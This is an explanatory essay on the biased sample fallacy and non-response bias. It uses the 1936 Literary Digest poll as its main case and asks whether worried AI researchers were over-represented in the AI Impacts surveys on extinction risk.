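# The Biased Sample Fallacy and Surveys of AI Researchers

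## What the biased sample fallacy is

The biased sample fallacy is the error of drawing a conclusion about a whole group from a sample that differs from the group in a way that matters to the conclusion. It is also called the fallacy of the unrepresentative sample, biased generalization or biased statistics. It is an error in inductive reasoning, where the premises make a conclusion likely but not certain. Logicians have counted bad inductions among the fallacies since at least the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Many of the standard examples come from opinion polls, especially the *Literary Digest* poll that wrongly predicted the winner of the 1936 US presidential election. Critics have since alleged the same fallacy in the surveys of AI researchers run by the research organization AI Impacts.

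Bo Bennett gives a simple example in *Biased Sample Fallacy*, an entry in the online fallacy catalogue Logically Fallacious. A survey of 1,000 homeowners in Beverly Hills finds that 99% of them own two or more cars worth $100,000 each on average, and someone concludes that Americans are very wealthy. The same survey in Detroit would have had quite different results, and a survey of homeowners in either city leaves out renters.

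The inference has the form "a certain share of sample S has trait C, so the same share of population P has trait C." Bradley Dowden's *Generalizing from a Sample*, on LibreTexts, gives the example of a shopper who opens three cans of tomato sauce, finds two of them spoiled, and infers that two-thirds of that brand on the store's shelf is bad. Nothing is wrong with the form itself, which careful pollsters also use. The error is therefore an informal fallacy, which Patrick Hurley's *Informal Fallacies*, a chapter of the textbook *A Concise Introduction to Logic*, defines as one that a reader can detect only by looking at an argument's content. To find the fault in the Beverly Hills argument, for example, a reader has to know something about Beverly Hills.

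The sample is the part of a group that somebody examines, here the 1,000 homeowners. The target population is the whole group that the conclusion is about, here all Americans. Researchers usually draw the sample from a list, called the sampling frame. *Sample quality*, a textbook chapter from the University of Texas at Arlington, gives the example of a researcher who wanted to study social workers and picked 5,000 email addresses at random from the 100,000 on a professional association's list. That list was the sampling frame. Random selection guarded against a lopsided draw from the list, but social workers whose addresses were not on the list could not be selected.

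A representative sample resembles the target population in whatever bears on the question, but need not resemble it in other ways. Dowden points out that if a jar holds 888 jelly beans, half of them black and half white, one bean of each color makes a representative sample for color. The same people can therefore be a good sample for one question and a bad one for another. Michael LaBossiere (2002), in *A Fallacy Recognition Handbook*, imagines a poll on gun control at a meeting of the National Rifle Association. The poll is worthless as evidence of what Americans think, but not as evidence of what the association's members think.

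### How logicians classify the error

Textbooks and catalogues agree that the inference is bad but classify it differently. Hurley has no separate entry for it and includes it under hasty generalization, which occurs when a sample is probably unrepresentative because it is "either too small or not randomly selected". One of the chapter's examples is a survey of 100,000 voters in Orange County, California, 68% of whom intend to vote for the Republican candidate for governor. The arguer concludes that the Republican will win the state. The argument fails because Orange County was overwhelmingly Republican, and Hurley calls it a hasty generalization despite the large sample.

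The Fallacy Files' *Unrepresentative Sample* reverses that arrangement. There the unrepresentative sample is the broader category, and hasty generalization is the subtype in which the sample misrepresents the population because it is too small. Both fall under weak analogy, on the ground that anyone who generalizes from a sample is treating it as analogous to the population. Bennett and Stephen Downes list the two fallacies separately, as does the Nizkor website's catalogue, which reproduces Labossiere's *Fallacies* (1995) and has entries for "Biased Sample" and "Hasty Generalization". In Downes's *Hasty Generalization*, proving the error only requires comparing the size of the sample with that of the population.

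Thomas Leddy (1986), in *Is There a Fallacy of Small Sample?*, argues that the textbooks' second entry, the fallacy of small sample, is not a separate fallacy. Someone who tastes a teaspoon of milk, finds it sour and pours away the gallon has relied on a sample of one but has committed no fallacy, because the teaspoon was representative of the carton. A small sample misleads when the population varies and a few cases cannot capture that variation. Leddy considers the objection that a farmer would be foolish to plant a prune orchard because a single tree had done well, regardless of whether representativeness matters. He replies that this is foolish because prune trees differ from one another, and that one tree would be enough if they all behaved alike. He concludes that "too small" always means "too small to be representative".

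This seems right as a point of logic, but keeping two names is still useful because the remedies differ. Collecting more data in the same way helps when a sample is too small, but not when it is skewed. The catalogues' own examples sometimes blur this distinction. In the Fallacy Files' *Hasty Generalization*, a cook sprinkles spices on a pot of soup, forgets to stir, tastes a spoonful from the top and wrongly decides that the soup is spicy enough. The entry files this under samples that are too small, yet more spoonfuls from the top would have misled the cook just as badly. In Logically Fallacious' *Hasty Generalization*, four out of five dentists recommend a brand, but only five were asked, and a random poll of 1,000 finds that just 20% recommend it. Bennett attributes the first result to an anomaly common in small samples. But if the true share is 20%, five dentists picked at random will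 include four or more who recommend the brand only about once in 150 tries, so it would be reasonable to ask how the advertiser found the five.

Definitions also differ somewhat on whether the bias has to be deliberate. Bennett's covers a sample that is biased "or chosen in order to make it appear" that the population is other than it is. The "or" leaves room for accidental bias, although Bennett goes on to contrast hasty generalization with a sample "specifically chosen from a select group", which suggests a deliberate choice. LaBossiere says explicitly that people gather slanted samples both intentionally and unintentionally, and often out of laziness. In one of the handbook's examples, a pacifist group wants to know what Americans think about gun control. The organizer puts the survey form in the group's own newsletter to save on postage, with no intent to deceive, and 95% of the replies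 favor gun control laws.

Some authors use a separate name for the dishonest version. Changing Minds' *Unrepresentative Sample* calls leaving out data on purpose the "fallacy of exclusion". Kahane and Cavender, in a passage from *Logic and Contemporary Rhetoric* quoted in the online Illogic Primer's *Unrepresentative Sample*, observe that "biased statistics" can mean either an unrepresentative sample or the deliberate suppression of unfavorable figures. The broader usage is more sensible, because the surveyor's intent doesn't affect the strength of the inference. The pacifists' 95% would be exactly as poor a guide to American opinion if the organizer had rigged it. A critic can therefore say that a survey commits the biased sample fallacy without accusing anyone of bad faith.

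### Downes's two-part test

Downes (1995), in *Unrepresentative Sample*, tells the critic to show that the sample differs from the population in a relevant way, and then that this difference probably changes the conclusion. His example is a poll of a hundred people in Calgary that supposedly proves the Reform Party will sweep Canada. Calgarians tend to be more conservative than other Canadians, and conservatives are more likely to vote Reform, so the poll probably overstates the party's national support.

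*Unrepresentative Sample* also quotes a case from the statistician Chatfield that meets both parts of the test just as clearly. After a hurricane in Puerto Rico, residents filed 10,000 damage claims, and the US government proposed to set its total grant by adding up the first 100 and multiplying by 100. Small claims take less preparation and so tend to arrive first. The early claims therefore differed from the rest in size, which was what the government wanted to estimate.

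A biased sample is harder to judge when the skew may have nothing to do with the trait being measured. If someone used the hundred Calgarians to estimate how many Canadians are left-handed, their politics would be no reason to object, since nobody has a reason to connect handedness with voting Reform. An online tutorial, the University of Hong Kong's *Samples and biases*, gives a less clear-cut example. Researchers who want to know the average mercury level in local fish take one netful from every square mile of water. Their net has three-inch holes, so the smallest fish escape. The researchers may have no reason to think that small fish carry more or less mercury than big ones, but it is possible that they do.

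The tutorial calls this sample biased because it uses the word for any sample in which some members of the population were more likely to be included than others. Downes would want evidence that size is correlated with mercury before calling the inference a fallacy. The tutorial's usage describes how a sample was selected and Downes's describes the result, but arguments about surveys often treat the first as proof of the second. Almost every real survey is biased in the tutorial's sense, because people who are willing and have time are more likely to answer, but this doesn't establish whether the figures are wrong or by how much.

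A large sample does not correct a skew that bears on the question. By the usual formula, Hurley's sample of 100,000 Orange County voters would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but it would still reveal almost nothing about California. A margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected. It shrinks as more people answer, but it does not account for biased sampling, as Scientific American's *Where are the Real Errors in Political Polls?* explains. Random selection at a later stage does not correct a bad sampling frame either. A textbook exercise in Oklahoma State University's *Inductive Reasoning and Arguments* describes drug tests on 25,000 American drivers, at random times of day, in randomly selected restaurants along freeways. The tests missed everyone who does not stop at such restaurants, and the random choice of times gave too much weight to people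 driving at four in the morning.

Modern pollsters try to correct for biased samples but do not always succeed. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Jay Chooi (2026) examined a survey of the 2024 US presidential election whose 60,000 respondents had been matched to the adult population. Trump voters were still underrepresented, and although the imbalance was tiny, Chooi found reductions of more than 99% in the effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would have been equally accurate. With a reduction that large, 10,000 responses give a less accurate estimate than 100 random ones would.

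A small random sample is the reverse case. Suppose a population is evenly split on a question and a researcher asks ten people at random. About a third of the time, their answers will split seven to three or worse. OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, notes that this does not invalidate random sampling, since statistical procedures already allow for chance. Under Downes's test, the researcher has not committed the biased sample fallacy, because the selection did not favor either side. The researcher would be wrong only to report the seven-to-three split as if it were precise.

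The biased sample fallacy is also called "loaded sample" or "loaded statistics", so it is easily confused with a loaded question, which is a different fault. A loaded question pushes people toward an answer by its wording. Survey researchers call a change in answers that comes from the wording a framing effect. Asking every member of the target population would remove any sampling problem, but the push from the wording would remain. The pacifists could have asked a perfectly neutral question in their newsletter and still have misjudged the country, and a slanted question can spoil a perfect random sample. A survey can have both faults, but finding one doesn't establish the other.

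### What a successful charge establishes

If the critic succeeds on both parts, the argument from the sample to the population fails, but its conclusion may still be true. The Republican in Hurley's example might still win California. To infer that the candidate will lose because the survey failed to show a win would be an appeal to ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of proof for a claim as proof against it. Hurley allows an exception when qualified people have searched properly and found nothing, as physicists did when they looked for the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The exception doesn't apply here because a botched survey isn't a proper search.

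Data from a biased sample can still be useful. A University of Texas online guide to common mistakes in statistics describes conclusions from biased samples as a form of extrapolation, and notes that the inferences still hold for the part of the population that was sampled. The Beverly Hills survey, for example, is decent evidence about homeowners in Beverly Hills. If the direction of the bias is known, the sample can also be evidence about everyone else. If only 20 of the hundred Calgarians had backed the Reform Party, one could fairly infer that the party would do no better in Canada as a whole, because the sample leaned in its favor.

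Much criticism of surveys observes only that the sample could be biased, without showing that it is. Any sample could be biased if somebody declined to answer, so this observation is almost uninformative on its own. In *How Should We Critique Research?*, the writer Gwern argues that so many objections are possible against any study that the mere existence of one means little, and that a good objection has some chance of changing what we would do. The biostatistician Irwin Bross had argued in 1960 that critics of a statistical finding should have to show that their rival explanation is tenable. The statistician Gelman (2017) found the advice in Bross's article against hit-and-run and speculative criticism surprisingly current.

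Bross's rule is demanding, and sometimes unfairly so, because the data that would prove a bias are often data nobody has. People who did not answer a survey have left no record of what they think. The researcher also shares the burden of proof. If a researcher draws a random sample and gets answers from all of it, no trait can systematically affect who is included. Other researchers should give readers some reason to believe that the people in the sample resemble those outside it. A critic who says "the sample could be biased" is fairly requesting that reason. The remark becomes an objection to the result when the critic can name a difference between the two groups, say which way it shifts the answers, and estimate roughly by how much.

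## How non-response distorts a survey, and by how much

To estimate how far off a survey is, a critic has to know at what stage people went missing. Some were never on the sampling frame, so nobody invited them. Others were invited but did not take the survey, which is called unit non-response. Others took it but skipped a question or stopped before reaching it, which is called item non-response.

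People can ignore a survey entirely or skip some of its questions, and a survey can have a lot of one kind of non-response and little of the other. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) examines a workplace survey that the US government sends to more than 1.7 million employees each year. In 2022, two-thirds of them did not respond, but fewer than 5% of those who did respond skipped the question about overall satisfaction. The two kinds of non-response compound. If 400 of 1,000 people invited take a survey and 300 of them answer the last question, the result for that question comes from 30% of the people invited.

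### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest* was an American weekly magazine whose postal polls had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 it mailed out about 10 million mock ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back, or 24%. *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, its final report (reproduced by History Matters), gave President Franklin Roosevelt 42.9% of the votes for the two main candidates, and gave his Republican challenger, Alf Landon, 370 of the 531 electoral votes. The editors described the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-candidate vote (60.8% of all votes, to Landon's 36.5%), so the poll had underestimated his share by 19.6 percentage points. Landon won 8 electoral votes.

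The usual explanation is that the sampling frame was biased. The *Digest* took most of its names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and in the Depression the people on those lists were richer than average and therefore, supposedly, Republican. The pollster George Gallup, whose own poll had picked Roosevelt, promoted this explanation throughout his career. Many textbooks repeat it, and the Fallacy Files uses it as the main example of an unrepresentative sample.

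Car and telephone owners favored Roosevelt, although the explanation implies that they should have voted for Landon. The evidence comes from May 1937, when Gallup's organization asked a national sample how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Peverill Squire analyzed the answers in 1988 and found that the *Digest* would have named the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it. He still attributed more of the error to the mailing list than to non-response, roughly 11 points compared with 7.

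Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reweighted the same data and reversed that ranking. Of the people in Gallup's sample who remembered getting a ballot, 64% said they had returned it, but the actual return rate was 24%, so Squire's calculation had given the *Digest*'s respondents too much weight. After correcting for this, Lusinchi estimates that 56.6% of the people on the mailing list backed Roosevelt. By that estimate, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error (62.5 − 56.6) and non-response for 13.7 (56.6 − 42.9). If everyone had returned their ballot, the *Digest* would have come slightly closer to the result than Gallup, who had Roosevelt at 55.7%.

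These figures are rough, despite the decimals. Only 764 people in Gallup's sample recalled receiving a ballot, and Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of picking people at random. The sample also overstated Roosevelt's support among people who had returned their ballots, and Lusinchi had to assume a similar overstatement among those who had not. Without that assumption, the list would account for about 2 points of the error and non-response for nearly 18, so non-response is the larger source of error with or without it.

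Other evidence also suggests that non-response skewed the *Digest*'s poll. In Chicago and two Pennsylvania cities, the *Digest* had mailed ballots to people on the voter registration rolls, so car and telephone lists could not have skewed the mailing, but the returns still favored Landon. Only one in five of the Chicago voters had replied. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Don Cahalan, the student who had proposed Gallup's questions, telephoned a random sample from the *Digest*'s own list. The sample had split its vote about evenly, as the city had, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned the ballot.

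Lusinchi's explanation is that people angry about Roosevelt's New Deal saw the poll as a chance to express that anger. Landon's supporters returned their ballots at a higher rate than Roosevelt's, whether they had a car, a telephone, both or neither. The rate was highest, about 40%, among Landon supporters who had neither, although that group was small.

### The bias formula

The 13.7 points follow from a formula that holds for any survey. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the people invited answer a question. Let *R* be the average answer among them, and *N* the average that the others would have given. On a yes-or-no question, the average is simply the share who say yes. The average for everyone invited is

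*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*

but the researcher sees only *R*. The error is the difference between the two:

bias = *R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*)

Non-response bias is the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the gap in opinion between those who did and those who did not. In the *Digest*'s case, 76.2% did not answer. Landon had 57.1% among respondents and, by Lusinchi's estimate, 39.1% among non-respondents, a gap of 18.0 points. The bias in Landon's favor was therefore 0.762 × 18.0, or 13.7 points. Any error from the sampling frame is additional, because this calculation includes only people who were on the list.

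The number of respondents does not appear in the formula. If the *Digest* had mailed 20 million ballots and the same kinds of people had replied at the same rates, it would have counted nearly 4.8 million votes and still been wrong by 13.7 points.

### How much the response rate reveals

The size of the bias depends on both the response rate and how much respondents differ from non-respondents. A survey with a 10% response rate has a bias of 1.8 points if the two groups differ by 2 points, while one with a 70% response rate has a bias of 6 points if they differ by 20. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) therefore treats falling response rates as a sign that the potential for bias has grown, but not necessarily the bias itself.

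The Pew Research Center compared its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, with a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This is reassuring about most questions, but half the people sampled for the more rigorous survey still did not respond, and both surveys could have missed the same kind of person.

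The most influential evidence is a 2008 compilation by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva of 959 estimates of bias from 59 studies that had some way of measuring it. *Nonresponse Bias*, a set of slides by Brick and Tourangeau on the same data, puts the correlation between a study's response rate and the size of its bias at −0.19. Higher response rates went with smaller biases, but they accounted for less than 4% of the variance. Much of the variation was between questions in the same survey, which all have roughly the same response rate. The National Research Council, citing 2006 work by Groves and other studies, also says that raising a survey's response rate does not automatically reduce its bias.

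Response rates still matter, though some readers took these findings to mean that they hardly do. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, found that some of the studies had more bias overall than others, and argue that a higher response rate should reduce bias on average across a survey's questions. Hedlin (2020), in *Is there a 'safe area'*, shows that for some combinations of the response rate and the correlation between people's opinions and their propensity to respond, the bias is small and the response rate has little effect on it. When few people respond, the correlation does not have to be strong to cause substantial bias. Lusinchi's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.15 between backing Landon and returning the ballot.

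The 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, had response rates of 33% in person and 38% online. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) estimated how much the survey's results would change if people's opinions had affected whether they responded. The correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most.

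### Correcting with the response ratio

The bias formula requires the opinions of people who did not answer, which are usually unknown. It is often easier to reason about the response ratio, *k*, which is the response rate among people with one opinion divided by the rate among people with the opposite opinion. Someone who suspects that worried researchers were more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys suspects that *k*, for worried relative to unworried researchers, was above 1.

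Suppose that a share *s* of the people invited hold a view, so that the odds of holding it are *s*/(1 − *s*). If holders are *k* times as likely to answer, the odds among respondents are *k* times as high. So if a share *p* of respondents hold the view, the true odds are

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ *k*

The share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If half of the respondents hold a view, for example, the observed odds are 1. With a response ratio of 2, the true odds are 0.5, and the true share is 0.5/1.5, or a third.

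| Share among respondents | True share if *k* = 1.5 | True share if *k* = 2 | True share if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 30% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% | 54% | 44% |

On the *Digest*'s figures, the odds for Landon over Roosevelt were 1,293,669 to 972,897, or 1.33. In the election they were 37.5 to 62.5, or 0.60. The frame and non-response together therefore over-represented Landon's voters relative to Roosevelt's by a factor of about 2.2 (1.33/0.60). Lusinchi estimates that the odds on the mailing list were 43.4 to 56.6, or 0.77. The list therefore contributed a factor of about 1.28 (0.77/0.60), and non-response contributed a factor of about 1.73 (1.33/0.77), which is the response ratio. About 31% of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with about 18% of Roosevelt's, and this modest difference was enough to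 make the forecast wrong.

This formula doesn't include the response rate either, but that rate limits how large *k* can be. If opinion is evenly divided and 90% of people answer, at least 80% of the less willing side must have answered, so *k* cannot exceed 1.25. At a response rate of 20% there is no such limit, since every reply could have come from the same side.

### Worst-case ranges

A researcher who does not want to guess *k* can calculate bounds by assuming first that none of the non-respondents hold the view, and then that all of them do. The true share among the people invited must lie between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response in the 1980 General Social Survey, gives the example of a survey in which 25% of people do not respond and half of the respondents are women. The share of women in the full sample could then be anything from 37.5%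 to 62.5%.

The width of this range always equals the non-response rate, so the range is seldom informative unless nearly everyone answers. In the *Digest* poll, Landon's support on the mailing list could have been anywhere from 14% to 90%. Any narrower range requires an assumption about the people who did not answer.

It often helps to ask what non-respondents would have to think for a survey's conclusion to fail. Landon had 57.1% support among the 23.8% who replied. If his support among non-respondents was below about 48%, some nine points lower than among respondents, Roosevelt would have led on the whole list.

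### What weighting can repair

Pollsters usually try to correct for non-response by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Auerbach gives a made-up example in which supervisors are half of a workforce but 90% of the respondents to a survey. In the example, 80% of supervisors and 20% of other employees are dissatisfied, so the raw result is 74% dissatisfied. Weighting each group at its true share of one half gives the correct figure of 50%.

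Weighting works if the supervisors who answered resemble the supervisors who did not, and the same is true of every other group. The National Research Council describes a survey on adult education that women were more likely to answer than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. It also describes how surveys overstate how common volunteering is, because people who volunteer are more likely to answer. Weighting by demographic traits cannot remove this error, because volunteers are more likely to answer within each demographic group.

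The *Digest* poll falls in between. Weighting the returns by car and telephone ownership would not have removed the bias, since Landon's supporters were readier to reply in every ownership group. But the postcards had also asked how people voted in 1932, and *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, by Chance, Kerr and Palmer, shows how the editors could have used the answers to adjust the returns. Of the respondents who said they had voted in 1932, 51% reported voting Republican, although the actual Republican share was just under 40%. Scaling the returns to match the 1932 result gives Roosevelt a majority of the electoral votes, with 276, but a near tie in the popular vote, which he won by 24 points. Past voting captured part of what made people reply, but probably not the anger of those who had since turned against him.

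Weighting can even make an estimate less accurate. In another of Auerbach's invented examples, half of a workforce is dissatisfied, as are 47% of survey respondents, so the raw figure is only 3 points too low. But satisfaction and engagement both help people become supervisors, and engaged employees are the ones who answer surveys. Dissatisfied people who became supervisors tend to be unusually engaged, so they are over-represented among the supervisors who answer, while dissatisfied non-supervisors are under-represented. Weighting by supervisory status lowers the estimate to 35%, which is 15 points too low.

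Auerbach suspects that weighting also moved the federal survey in the wrong direction. Of the employees who responded in 2022, 31% were not satisfied with their organization. Weighting by agency, sex, age, supervisory status and other traits raised this to 34%. But the dissatisfied share of replies fell steadily while the survey was open, from just under 35% at the start to just under 27% six weeks later. One would expect this if dissatisfied employees were keener to respond, because they would make up less of those yet to reply each day. Auerbach finds that the pattern fits a true dissatisfied share of about 20%, with dissatisfied employees about twice as likely as satisfied ones to respond on any given day.

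This estimate assumes that the daily ratio stayed roughly constant or changed only gradually. The 34% figure could still be right if satisfied employees became much more eager to respond as the weeks passed. Auerbach considers that less likely without some mechanism to explain it, since the same pattern appeared in 2018 and 2023 and across agencies. A more direct check is to persuade a random sample of non-respondents to answer. The National Research Council warns that such follow-ups are expensive and need a high response rate of their own.

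## The charge against the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It calls the series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. In the best-known result, from 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics object that worried researchers were more likely to answer, which would make the figure a poor guide to the field as a whole.

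Since the 2023 survey, AI Impacts has announced the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 2024 survey's median estimate for when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecast now looks poor, but that is not evidence of a biased sample, because a survey can accurately measure researchers' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The 2023 survey is more useful for judging the sample, because AI Impacts compared that year's respondents with people who had not replied.

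### The 2023 survey and its results

For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 emails bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

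The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50, or an equivalent reward, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The team first tested the payment on a tenth of the list, offering it to half of that group. That half replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders.

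One question went to every respondent. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Still, 68% rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones.

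### How many people did not answer

The charge has three premises: most of the people invited did not answer, those who did were more worried than those who did not, and the gap was large enough to change the headline result. The first is plainly true. Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26% but surveys that invited over 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This is a fair defense of the team's effort, but it is not evidence of what the other 85% think. Depending on how they would have answered, the share of invited researchers who would give at least 5% could be anywhere from 8% to 94%.

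Some versions of the charge exaggerate this premise by claiming that only about 3% of the people invited answered the extinction question. Besides the general question, each respondent got one of three versions, chosen at random, of a direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The version about the next 100 years got 655 answers, or 3.5% of the working addresses. The other two got 1,321 and 661, so 95% of respondents answered one of the versions. Random assignment makes each estimate less precise, but it cannot favor worried people.

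Few respondents skipped questions either. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, works through a worst case for the direct questions. If the least worried 5% of respondents had left early, and the least worried 5% of those who stayed had skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

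The 2022 survey is more open to this objection, because only 73% of its 738 respondents finished. The general question got 559 answers, and 48% of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower chance, the share among all 738 respondents would be 36%. The 2023 survey had far fewer drop-outs and found 38%. The fall from 48% could have occurred because unworried people had been abandoning the 2022 survey, or because opinions changed in the intervening year. The median chance given was 5% in both surveys.

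The 95% completion rate for 2023 excludes 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. Including them lowers the rate to 81%. They matter because some may have left in disapproval. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the example of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions.

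If all 492 would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. But they would have to be nearly unanimous, because the share would still be half if only about 35 of them would have given 5% or more. Many of them probably left before the survey first mentioned extinction, on the third page of questions. The people who left at this stage are therefore unlikely to have changed the median by themselves, though the much larger group who never opened the survey could have.

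### Whether respondents were more worried

Nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were, but Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. A critic can fairly say that the survey under-represents senior researchers and the companies that build the most advanced systems.

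These differences meet the first half of Downes's test only if the groups also differ in their opinions about risk, and they mostly don't. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall, so giving these respondents more weight would raise the overall figure very slightly. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the list. Suppose women were 12% of the people invited and 8% of respondents, and were 20 points less likely to give at least 5%. Correcting for this would lower the overall figure by less than one point.

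Matching on jobs and citations would not remove a skew caused by interest in AI risk, and there is some reason to suspect one. On the direct extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace concedes in the FAQ that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful wrote in to check that interested colleagues had been invited. The invitation was vague, but it included some of the team's names and affiliations, and links to earlier surveys.

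The same data limit how much these enthusiasts could have affected the result. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey described as having a particular interest in the topic. Even if all of them gave at least 5% and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not change.

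Researchers who refuse because they dislike this kind of survey could skew the result in the same direction. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One worried about "long-term" risks drawing attention away from systemic problems, and the other about advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common such refusers are, but Grace considers a case where they make up about 10% of non-respondents, and expects the effect to be small. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and other non-respondents resembled respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%.

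Neither effect alone would lower the median below 5%, but the two together could. If refusers were that common, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents with no particular interest in the topic, the share of researchers answering 5% or more would be about 49%. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes both effects are close to their maximum.

AI Impacts puts more weight on another test. Among respondents who had thought about the topic only "a little" or "very little", the median on the direct extinction questions was also 5%. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they care about it, so this is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. It is weaker evidence about the size of any remaining skew. Respondents favor round numbers, so a group's median could be 5% whether 51%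 of its members or a much larger majority answered at least 5%. The test also cannot show whether the survey missed people who have thought hard about AI risk and dismiss it.

One table in the paper's appendix probably contains a misprint that makes the critics' evidence look much stronger. In the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. The total for the survey is 38%, which would require almost nobody in the middle group to have given such an answer. The 71% and a neighboring figure of 41% seem to have been swapped.

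### How large a skew would change the result

The third premise depends on the response ratio between worried and unworried researchers. The table shows the true shares that different ratios would imply. The ratio may differ between the two columns because each uses a different cutoff for "worried."

| Response ratio | Gave at least 5% | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no skew) | 58% | 38% |
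| 1.4 | 49% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |

The median is sensitive to non-response. Correcting for non-response would push it below 5% if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as unworried ones (17% against 12%, for example). Lusinchi estimates that the corresponding ratio in the *Literary Digest* poll was 1.73. The AI survey itself had a similar gap between men and women, with men roughly one and a half times as likely to answer. It would therefore not be extraordinary if non-response had moved the median.

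The broader finding is more robust. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, nearly a third of the field would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and about a sixth would give them at least 10%. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter calculated that correcting for a threefold skew would cut the share giving at least 10% from about 40% to about 20%. The commenter thought this would be a significant revision, but probably no larger than the survey's other errors. The commenter also found a ratio of 3, or even 2, implausible, because the invitation was about progress in AI and there was no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect who responded so strongly.

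That argument is persuasive against a ratio of 3. The *Digest*'s readers knew exactly what the ballot would ask, and many were angry about it, whereas most of the AI researchers had much less to react to. AI Impacts also has some evidence that its name made little difference. In 2022, Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, every version got a response rate of 8% to 9%. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too.

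A ratio of 1.4 is much harder to rule out. The logo comparison could not do so, because it measured how many people replied, not what they believed. A better test would be to pay a random group of researchers much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents were less worried. Grace says AI Impacts could still do this.

### Timelines

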